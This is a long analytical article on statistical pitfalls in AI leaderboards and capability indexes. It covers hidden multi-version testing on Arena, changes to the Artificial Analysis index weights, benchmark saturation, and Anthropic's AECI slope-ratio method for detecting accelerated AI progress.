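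LMArena's figure covers only luck, while the paper's simulation also includes real differences between versions. LMArena considers those differences a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Luck can still matter when votes are few. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena to list a model, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 25 points separated first place from eighth.

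Private testing also gives developers data. Arena shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased models it tests, and Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts they received from 5.9% to 19.4%. Raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the experiment is weak evidence about real voters. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard's rankings correlate with Arena's at 98.6%, though a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of data. If training on Arena data does raise Arena scores, collecting new votes won't remove the gain, because the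 new voters will have similar tastes.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply to the paper, it planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels a model "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, and keeps the label until "enough" new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them.

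How much the new votes reduce the rating's inflation depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after, the rating would keep about three-fifths of the original inflation. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the inflation entirely, but this step isn't described in the policy.

### Auditing a lead without knowing how many versions there were

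Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a top-ranked leaderboard model its developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden versions the developer could have tried before the published lead stopped being convincing.

Yang and Chen's null hypothesis is that none of the developer's versions is truly better than a particular competitor, a fixed, publicly listed model. A large lead by luck is most likely if all the versions are exactly as good as the competitor, so Yang and Chen calculate how often a lead of the observed size would arise in that case. If it would arise 5% of the time or less, they call the lead certified.

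The calculation has three main inputs besides the lead itself. One is k, the number of versions. Another, ρ_w, is the lowest correlation between the scores of any two versions. The last, ρ_b, is the correlation between the developer's model and the competitor, which an auditor can estimate from their answers to each item. If m is the lead in units of one model's standard error, the chance of a lead larger than m is:

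the average over G of 1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k

G is the part of the error that affects every version's lead equally, such as an unlucky result for the competitor. It has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For any fixed G, the formula uses the same Φ^k as the calculation for the best of k scores.

The lowest correlation matters because an average can hide an unusual version. If a developer has 20 near-copies and one very different model, the average correlation is high, but the different model still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

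The next table applies Yang and Chen's thresholds to the 500-item test, with ρ_b at 0.5 and a standard error of 2.05 points for each model.

| Assumption | Lead needed, in standard errors of the lead | Lead needed on the 500-item test |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1.64 | 3.4 points |
| 27 versions, correlation at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.7 |
| 27 versions, correlation at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 5.5 |
| 27 versions, correlation at least 0.42 | 2.77 | 5.7 |
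| 27 versions, any correlation | 2.90 | 5.9 |

A 4-point lead would pass if the developer had tested one version, but would fail under all of these assumptions if it had tested 27. The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that divides the 5% error allowance by the number of attempts. It works whatever the correlation is, but requires a larger lead than necessary when the versions are similar.

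Choosing a realistic correlation is difficult. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU and the maths test GSM8K. The median correlation between pairs of versions was 0.89 across all the items, but only 0.46 for the equally weighted average of the two benchmark scores. GSM8K had 9% of the items but accounted for about 91% of the variance in that average, because smaller benchmarks give noisier scores. The versions also agreed much less on its questions. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92. An auditor could reasonably defend either 0.46 or 0.92, depending on what kind of new test the score should generalise to.

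### What the audit found

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one developer's model was better than an adjacent model from another developer. Only three of the leads passed the ordinary test, which assumes a single version, so most were too small to show which model was better even before considering hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

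The researchers then assumed 27 versions, the number Meta tested on Arena, and a correlation of at least 0.56. The main method certified none of the three leads. For one of them, it gave no result because the two models were too similar for its assumptions, but that lead passed the Bonferroni correction.

The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. In the simplest calculation, that lead could withstand up to 17 hidden versions with a correlation of at least 0.56, or up to 30 with a correlation of at least 0.71. After Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the correlation with the competitor and in the standard error, these limits fell to 8 and 11. On the leaderboard's second version, a fourth-placed model with a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed at 27 versions under every adjustment in their main table.

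A lead that is "not margin-certified" is too small to rule out the null hypothesis under the stated assumptions, but the leading model may still be better than its competitor. The method doesn't estimate how many versions anyone tested, so a developer that tested one version and won narrowly would get the same verdict as one that tested 27 and hid 26. Yang and Chen say they make no claim about whether any developer tested models in secret. The number 27 comes from another company's conduct on another platform, so it is an illustration and not a finding about these developers.

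They also tried the method on Arena, using 135,632 published battles. Ratings of models from the same developer were almost uncorrelated, probably in part because each model has its own battles and opponents. With so little shared error, each additional version gives the developer nearly a full extra chance of a lucky rating. The leader's margin of 2.47 standard errors passed the ordinary test but not the test adjusted for 27 versions. Arena's actual ranking uses a different statistical procedure, so this result is only indicative.

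### Remedies and their limits

Disclosing the number of versions tested would let readers make only a rough estimate of the inflation, because it also depends on how strongly the versions' errors correlate. For ten versions on the 500-item test, the expected gain is 3.2 points if the errors are independent and 1.0 if they correlate at 0.9. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every version's score, which would be more informative. TechCrunch reported that Arena rejected the idea, saying that it "makes no sense" to show scores for pre-release models. Singh and colleagues also suggest a limit, such as three private versions at a time. Going from 27 versions to three would cut the expected gain by more than half, provided that the developer couldn't test more versions later.

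It can also be hard to say what counts as an attempt. A developer may test one version, study its failures, retrain it and test again, so each version depends on earlier results. Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover this case. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask for a record of how the developer fixed its list of candidates before seeing any results, but acknowledge that a declared count doesn't prove the developer followed that procedure.

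Testing the chosen version again on fresh items is a better remedy, because it works without knowing k or the correlation. In the earlier example with real differences between versions, the best of ten scored 3.5 points above the group's average. On 500 new items it would average 0.7 points above, which is its true advantage. The developer should publish the second score alone, since averaging it with the first would bring back half of the inflation. The developer must also accept a disappointing score, because testing the runner-up on the same new items would make those items part of the selection. A fresh test of the same kind also can't reveal that a developer has tuned its model to that kind of test.

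Testing only the released model would have prevented the mismatch in the Llama 4 case, but it doesn't solve the best-of-k problem, because the released model may be the one of 27 versions with the luckiest score. Arena first responded to the Leaderboard Illusion paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed and thought this didn't address the paper's point. Checking that the released model is the one Arena tested is also hard when people can use the model only through a company's servers. Anyone can download an open model and make the comparison, but for a closed model Arena relies largely on the developer's written assurance.

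## Choosing or changing the tests once results are known

A developer can inflate a score by choosing among versions of a model, and a publisher can have a similar effect by choosing among tests, even if it doesn't prefer any model. Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2 points due to chance in the choice of questions. The publisher expects model A to do at least as well as model B. If A scores more than 2 points below B, the publisher reexamines the tests, finds some that are old or badly graded, and replaces the whole set. Otherwise it keeps them.

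A will finish about half a point ahead on average and will lead 58% of the time, even if every replacement is an improvement and the publisher never looks for tests that suit A. The bias arises because the publisher reviews the tests after one kind of result but not after the opposite one. If it reviewed them whenever the gap exceeded 2 points in either direction, neither model would gain. A publisher who drew up four equally good sets of tests and used the one most favourable to A would give A an advantage of about 2.1 points.

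### How much the mix of questions matters

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues described the problem early on in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). Using examples from fields such as language processing and computer vision, they showed that choosing different tasks could significantly change how algorithms compared. They called this a lottery because a method can look superior for reasons other than being a better algorithm. *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers word claims to have beaten the state of the art, cites later work that makes a similar point, including a study of how dataset choice biases comparisons in time-series forecasting.

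*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, which collects 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks and labels each question by subject, skill and cultural focus. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on about 33,000 of the English questions. When the subject changed from science to art and sports, 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) swapped order. The typical model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart.

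The researchers also drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and to match the subject proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only about a quarter of Chatbot Arena, though people use both to judge general ability. A model's average score varied by 3.4 percentage points across the four mixes in English and 5.0 in Korean.

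Some mixes are harder than others, so some of that variation probably affected all the models alike, which wouldn't change their ranking. The overall order also stayed broadly intact, so a change of mix matters most for models whose scores are already close. For example, when the researchers built an English test for a legal chatbot, the top two models, both from the Qwen family, changed places.

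### Three versions of one index

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index twice in four days, just as OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra. On version 4.1, Astra scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. On version 4.2, released on 4 September, they scored 55 and 57. On version 4.3, released on 7 September, both scored 53. The table shows each test's weight as a percentage.

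| Test | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (private) | – | 15 | 15 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office tasks) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | 5 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (private) | – | – | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 10 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience (private) | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 |
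| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – |
| CritPt (private answers) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total private** | **18** | **40** | **45** |

Artificial Analysis (2026) said the private share doubled from version 4.1 to version 4.2. The share slightly more than doubled, from 18% to 40%, according to the weights Artificial Analysis published in June.

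The comparison involves the same two models throughout, so changes to the tests, their weights and their grading must have narrowed the gap. Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf and Fable scored 26.2%, a lead worth 0.7 index points at the test's 10% weight. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 52.0%, which is worth another 0.7 points. The rest of the change must come from the tests that lost weight, the other new tests and changes to the grading. For instance, version 4.2 halved the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 rating points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

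Rounding also makes the shift between the last two versions hard to measure. A published gap of 2 points could be anything from just over 1 to just under 3, and in a published tie either model could be ahead by almost 1 point. Version 4.3 may therefore have moved the two models relative to each other by anything from almost 0 to almost 4 points.

### What the record supports

The company's chief executive has said that internal results prompted the timing of the changes. He gave saturation as a reason, meaning that leading models scored too close to a test's ceiling for it to distinguish between them. He also said the company had already planned the new tests for version 5, and he denied any outside influence. The company has disclosed an investor tie, which is a reason to examine the changes closely but isn't evidence that an investor affected them.

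The record gives fairly good support to the claim about planning. Both September announcements described the new tests as parts of version 5 that the company was bringing forward, and all four were in version 5 when it came out in October. But a list of planned tests doesn't determine when they should enter the index or how much they should count. Version 5 gave GDP.pdf a weight of 5%, half its September weight.

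Saturation explains less of the change in weights. Between versions 4.1 and 4.2, 34% of the index's weight moved from some tests to others. GPQA Diamond, the only test the company called saturated in its announcement of version 4.2, accounted for 6 of those 34 points. The case is better for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 19 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that separates the two models by that much is useful, but the gap also helped Astra in the index.

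The evidence for favouritism is weak. Astra led three of the four new or upgraded tests, but a model that was only as good as its rival would lead at least three of four 31% of the time. Two Claude models, Fable and Opus 5, came first and second on AA-Briefcase, the new test with the largest weight. A publisher who wanted to help OpenAI could have left that test out.

Fable's lead disappeared as the private share rose, but that alone doesn't show that its earlier lead came from training on public tests. Fable led the largest new private test, and GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which both helped Astra, are public.

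However, the chief executive's statement shows that the timing depended on results. That is enough to create the kind of bias described in the opening example, whatever the company's motives. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made the same changes that week if Astra had been 5 points ahead, so the direction and size of any bias are unknown. A careful reader would treat the tie as a result on version 4.3 and not as evidence that Astra had caught up.

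Artificial Analysis could have made this easier to see. When it updated its graders and one test in August, it reported that rankings had stayed largely the same and scores had risen slightly, but it gave no such comparison in its two September announcements. In its 9 September post on Astra, it said that the model tied for first place but did not mention that Fable had led by 2 points on the version in use five days earlier.

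### Version 5 and the gap to open models

Version 5 came out on 28 October and was a bigger change. Tests new to the index made up 40% of the weight, and a harder selection of CritPt questions another 10%. The gap between the best proprietary and best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12.

A reader might conclude that open models were further behind than the old version had suggested. This could be right, because easy tests compress differences. Suppose two models score 95% and 92% on an easy test, and 60% and 48% on a hard one. The gap is 3 points on the easy test and 12 on the hard one, even though the difference in ability is the same, with the better model's odds of success a little over 1.6 times the other's on both tests.

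The example can't be the whole explanation, because the leading models' overall scores on the earlier version were far below 95. Scores on some individual tests may have been close to the maximum, but the new tests may also reward skills that the proprietary developers have concentrated on. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite its much lower overall score, which is one sign that the gap depends on the type of task.

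To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need both models' results on every old and new test. If the odds ratio was about the same on both sets, the wider gap would mostly reflect the change in difficulty. If it was much larger on the new tests, those tests would be measuring a skill at which open models really were weaker, and the analyst would have to judge whether that skill deserves half of the index.

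Publishers have no formula for choosing tests, so they must use judgement, and they do so knowing which models have done well recently. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### How common saturation is

If publishers never changed their tests, their indexes would slowly lose the ability to separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score on each with the fifth-best and calculated:

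saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the top five models have almost the same score and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

This count depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the analysis. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their index is 0.75. With the usual standard error it would be 0.0001, because 1,000 questions are enough to tell those two models apart. The study sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only 18% stayed in the same band when the researchers used the full number of questions.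 The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is more reliable for identifying the most saturated benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how close the models are to the ceiling. If five models all scored about 20%, the benchmark would count as saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this would really be stagnation and that a new kind of model might end it.

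Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and size affect its saturation most. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the saturation index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

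### What private tests protect against

Artificial Analysis says it raised the private share of its index to make the tests harder to game. Akhtar and colleagues doubt that privacy protects a benchmark in the long run, because they found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so a simple comparison of the two groups could hardly have found a significant difference. The study provides no good evidence that privacy delays saturation, but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

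A private test stops models from memorising published answers, but it doesn't stop them from getting better at the task, or developers from training on similar tasks once the format is known. Either could eventually bring every leading model close to the maximum score, so a private test may saturate even if it has prevented cheating.

Privacy is also incomplete in practice. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their providers' servers, so those companies still receive the questions, and the protection depends partly on the companies not keeping or using them. For CritPt, only the solutions are private.

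The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the answer key for AA-LCR and raised the time limit for SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds, because its grader had been failing some slow but correct programs. Both tests are public, so an outsider could have found these faults. If AA-Briefcase, which is private, has similar faults, readers must rely on the company to find them. They must also trust that the company didn't choose the tasks with particular models' results in mind.

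Publishers can reduce this drawback without giving up the benefit. Artificial Analysis has released a small set of example tasks for AA-Briefcase, which shows the style of the test but doesn't let anyone verify the scored items. A publisher could also let an independent reviewer see the whole set, or release each batch of questions after replacing it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, including rotating hidden subsets.

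### Whether models do better on benchmarks that developers report

Developers can also bias an index by training their models for certain benchmarks or reporting only flattering results. Ho and colleagues tested the ECI for this bias by comparing benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had published a result with those on which none had.

The researchers compared two groups of benchmarks, the nine reported and ten unreported ones with results for the most models. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the groups would be about equally hard. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, and included one benchmark in both groups to put the two sets of estimates on the same scale. They repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

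Capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 points on the published ECI scale. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, though at their estimate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

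With so few benchmarks, the test could have missed a bias that matters. A rough calculation from the average p-value suggests the difference had to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. Even a somewhat smaller bias could reorder the study's top ten models, which were very close together.

The method also can't detect a gain that all models share. If every developer trained for a benchmark and every model's odds of success on it doubled, the fit would lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. The result is an average over all models, so a large bias in one developer's scores might have little effect on it.

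The sorting of benchmarks was also crude. A benchmark counts as "optimized-for" if even one of the eight developers reported a result on it once, and developers may train for benchmarks they never mention. Ho and colleagues had also tried to avoid collecting results for models heavily optimised for one benchmark. This was sensible for estimating general capability, but it removed some of the cases that a search for gaming should find.

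A sharper test would look at each developer separately and ask whether its models do better on the benchmarks it reports than on those that only its rivals report. Comparing developers' published scores with independent runs of the same benchmarks would help to separate selective reporting from training for the test. (Benchmarks that a developer has built or chosen itself raise further problems.)

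### Rules, parallel versions and linked scales

The most direct remedy is to announce the rules for changing an index before the results are known. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide at the design stage when they will revise or retire a benchmark. An index publisher could, for example, commit to replacing any test on which the top five models score within a stated margin of each other, and to making changes only on fixed dates. Artificial Analysis had something like a timing rule. It says it "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches, but it chose when to make exceptions and made one just as a major model came out.

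Advance notice lets developers prepare for the new tests. The publisher can limit this preparation by announcing the criteria and the date but not the questions. Fixed dates may also leave a saturated or faulty test in the index for a few extra months, so the rules should allow urgent corrections, provided the publisher reports how each one affects the ranking.

Another remedy is to publish scores from the old and new versions side by side. Doing so in September would have shown Fable's lead going from 5 points to 2 to none, and let readers judge the changes for themselves. It would also keep readers from thinking that models had become worse when only the test had changed. For example, the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3 in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

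Outsiders currently do some of this work. Raschka keeps the version 4.3.2 scores from 24 October beside the version 5 scores in his gallery of models. To compare four periods of the index, the blogger datamager had to get the old leaderboards from the Internet Archive because Artificial Analysis no longer shows them. But an archive covers only models that existed before the change. To compare new models on both versions, the company would have to keep running the old tests, and a run of version 4.3 cost $7.63 per task for Fable 5.1. Running both versions for a few months would limit the expense and cover the period when the choice of version is most likely to be disputed.

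A publisher can also put the versions on a single scale, as Artificial Analysis attempts with its Progress Index. The usual method uses models scored on both versions to convert one set of scores into the other. datamager's scale, for instance, places OpenAI's o1 at 1200, GPT-4 Turbo at 530 and the leading models of 2026 at about 1900.

The conversion works only if the models used to link the versions have consistent relative scores on both. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 51 on version 4.2 and 47 on version 4.3. If we link the versions through Sol and Astra, 4 points on the old scale become 6 on the new one, and a model with 59 on version 4.2 would get 59 on version 4.3. If we link them through Sol and Fable, 6 points remain 6, and the same model would get 55. Using many models averages out such differences, and linking individual benchmarks, as the ECI does, uses more of the data than linking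 the totals.

A linked scale is therefore useful for following progress over several years, where a few points matter little, but not for deciding which of two close models is ahead. It also can't correct for a biased choice of tests. If a publisher added a test because of how a particular model had done on it, the linked score would include the effect of that choice, and linking would hide the break between versions that might have led readers to question it.

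## Scores built on benchmarks the developer chose

Artificial Analysis picks tests for models that other companies make, while Anthropic computes a composite score, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), for its own models, mostly from tests that nobody outside the company can see. It introduced the score in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, to help judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

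That judgement matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for the pace to double, so that two years of progress happen in one. A capability index can show a change in pace but not its cause.

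### What the AECI contains

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's item response model but applies it to a different, mostly private matrix of scores. In April the matrix covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Each configuration counts as a separate model, so a model tested with and without step-by-step reasoning appears twice.

Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones. Suppose an error in this link makes the internal tests look 4 points harder than they are. If every Claude model took mainly internal tests, all their scores would be about 4 points too high relative to other companies' models, but the trend among Claude models wouldn't change. If the older Claude models took mainly public tests and the newest took mainly internal ones, the improvement from old to new would look about 4 points larger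 than it was. Anthropic doesn't state which tests each model took, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable to public ECI values, and it changed the name the day after publication to distinguish them. The trends look similar. Before Mythos Preview, Claude models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Ho and colleagues' estimate for leading models is about 13 points a year on the public scale. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because a point may not mean the same thing on both scales.

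### How the slope ratio works

To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's highest-scoring configuration and drops any model that didn't beat all the earlier ones. It then chooses one of the remaining models as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and calculates:

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means no change of pace, and 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. The ratio doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how large its units are, because both cancel out. But it measures a change in the pace of progress only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which the benchmark data alone can't establish.

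Anthropic tried each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Taken literally, that range runs from just under a doubling to more than a quadrupling. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it one model later, at Opus 4.6.

An invented example shows why the range is so wide. Six models released at months 0, 6, 12, 16, 20 and 24 score 130, 136, 142, 146, 150 and 154, a rise of exactly one point a month. A seventh model, released at month 26, scores 162, which is 6 points above that trend. The table gives the slope ratio for three breakpoints, with the breakpoint model included in both lines, and how that ratio shifts if the last score or its date changes slightly.

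| Breakpoint | Last model scores 162 | Scores 159 | Scores 165 | Scores 162, but two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth model | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Fifth model | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Sixth model | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

With the latest breakpoint, the later line runs through only two data points, so a 3-point error in the last score changes the ratio by 1.5. Anthropic's intervals for recent models extend about 3 to 7 points on either side of the estimate. Releasing the same model two months later would halve the ratio.

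Release dates are partly a business decision. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company published the system card. The company acknowledges that its trend line has few data points, but argues that the line has been steady enough for a real departure to stand out. That is a fair argument that Mythos Preview scored above the trend, but a much weaker basis for estimating a new rate of progress.

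Using only the score from each model's best configuration could also exaggerate a recent rise in scores, because a model tested at five effort levels has more chances of a lucky result than a model tested at one level.

### The company's own checks

Anthropic refitted the AECI 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the middle 95% of the results as each model's interval. This shows whether a score depends on a handful of benchmarks. But the refits share most of their benchmarks, so their results vary less than results from entirely new sets would. For a simple average, results from random 80% subsets spread only half as widely as results from new sets of the full size. If that is roughly true of the AECI, and Anthropic doesn't correct for it, the intervals would need to be about twice as wide to account for chance differences in which benchmarks exist.

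The company also removed whole families of benchmarks and whole groups of models, which is a harder test because similar benchmarks may all favour the same model. It says the slope ratio was relatively stable in these experiments, but it doesn't give the ratios.

A third check refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then. Any new leading model might look like a break in the trend when it appears, especially if the ECI method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If earlier Claude models had also looked like breaks at first but later fit the trend, the Mythos Preview result would mean little. Anthropic explains the purpose of this check in the system card but doesn't report the results.

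Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. Two cybersecurity tests in its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest how large this effect could be. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, Mythos Preview built a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials on a test based on Firefox crashes, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the two scored 83.1% and 78.8%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were about 25 times those of Opus 4.8 on the first test and 1.3 times on the second. An index made up of tests like the first would show a large gap between the models, which would nearly disappear in an index made up of tests like the second.

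Anthropic uses the "natural" set of capability benchmarks that it already tracks. This is better than choosing benchmarks after seeing Mythos Preview's scores, and it rules out the most obvious form of such selection if the company includes everything it tracks. Anthropic concedes that the natural set has its own selection effect. Staff probably track what they are trying to improve, so the index may rise fastest in the areas the company works on most. The set also changes as staff add harder tests and stop running saturated ones. In April, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is one reason the interval around its score was wide.

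### Whether the bend lasted

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line. At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

In later system cards, Anthropic added new models and re-estimated the scores of some old ones. The table shows the published AECI values, with the number of benchmarks in brackets where Anthropic gives it.

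| Model | May card | June card | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 (11) | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 (11) | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 (11) | 158.9 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 161.3 (67) | 161.3 (67) | 159.5 (97) |
| Opus 5 | – | – | 162.1 (40) | 160.7 (64) |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | – | 162.0 (46) |

Mythos 5 provided the first test of the bend, because it was the next model to advance the frontier. A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration produce the same slope ratio at the time of the jump, so only later models' scores can show which one occurred. Suppose an eighth model in the invented example appears at month 32. If scores were now rising at 4 points a month, it would score 186. If the line had only shifted up by 6 points, it would score 168, and the ratio at the latest breakpoint would fall from 4.0 to 1.6.

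In June, about two months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3, about 2.4 points above the best Mythos Preview version. The old trend would have added about 2.3 points in that time. A slope of 28.8 points a year would have added about 4.8, and a slope of 67.4 about 11. Anthropic concluded that the trend had its old slope but had shifted up once, and that this was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

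The result is strong evidence against the steepest slope but much weaker evidence against the gentler one. The interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, which easily includes a gain of 4.8 points. Anthropic doesn't publish an interval for the gap itself.

By September, Anthropic had reported a score of 162.0 for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. This was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after about three months. The old trend predicted a gain of a little over 3 points, and the gentler of the two steeper slopes predicted about 7. Anthropic now describes Mythos Preview as a one-time event that shifted the whole trend line. Two successive models have fitted this description, so it is the best reading of the published numbers, although a second jump next year would suggest that "one-time" was premature.

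In the spring, some outside commentators suggested that Anthropic had trained a larger model than before, which would also produce a single jump, but they had no reliable estimate of the computing power involved. The July result complicates that explanation a little because Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. If Mythos models are larger, size alone no longer accounts for the higher level. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" at that point.

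### How the method changed

In April, Anthropic reported slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3. The June and September cards don't update the ratio and instead compare each model with a single line fitted to the frontier before Mythos Preview. The change is defensible because distance from a fixed line is easier to interpret than a slope through two or three points, but it means readers can't see how far the ratio would have fallen once Mythos 5 joined the frontier.

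The number of benchmarks has varied widely. Anthropic used 11 for Opus 4.8, down from 25 at previous launches, and didn't explain why it used fewer. It scored Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the same 11, so the ranking of the three models is fair.

Anthropic also refits the whole index for each report, which changes the scores of earlier models. Between the summer and September cards, Mythos 5 fell by 1.8 points and Opus 5 by 1.4. These shifts are well within Anthropic's error bars, as the company points out, but they are larger than Mythos 5.1's 1.3-point lead over Opus 5. A reader who compared the September figure for Mythos 5.1 (161.98) with the July figure for Opus 5 (162.1) would wrongly conclude that Opus 5 scored higher.

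Anthropic has also been inconsistent about which models count as frontier. In July, Opus 5 had the highest score the company had ever measured, but Anthropic plotted it as a non-frontier point because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5, which left the slope ratios unchanged. In September, it called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". Leaving Opus 5 out probably didn't hide any acceleration, since a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is below the old pace. But the later line has so few data points that the rule for which models count should stay the same from one report to the next.

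### Whether AI caused the jump

A large and lasting bend would cross the policy's threshold only if automation were the likely cause. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that it wasn't.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic says this is also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

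The second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. This is true, but it also limits the AECI as a warning system, because staff will have been using a model for months by the time its effect on research appears in its successors' scores.

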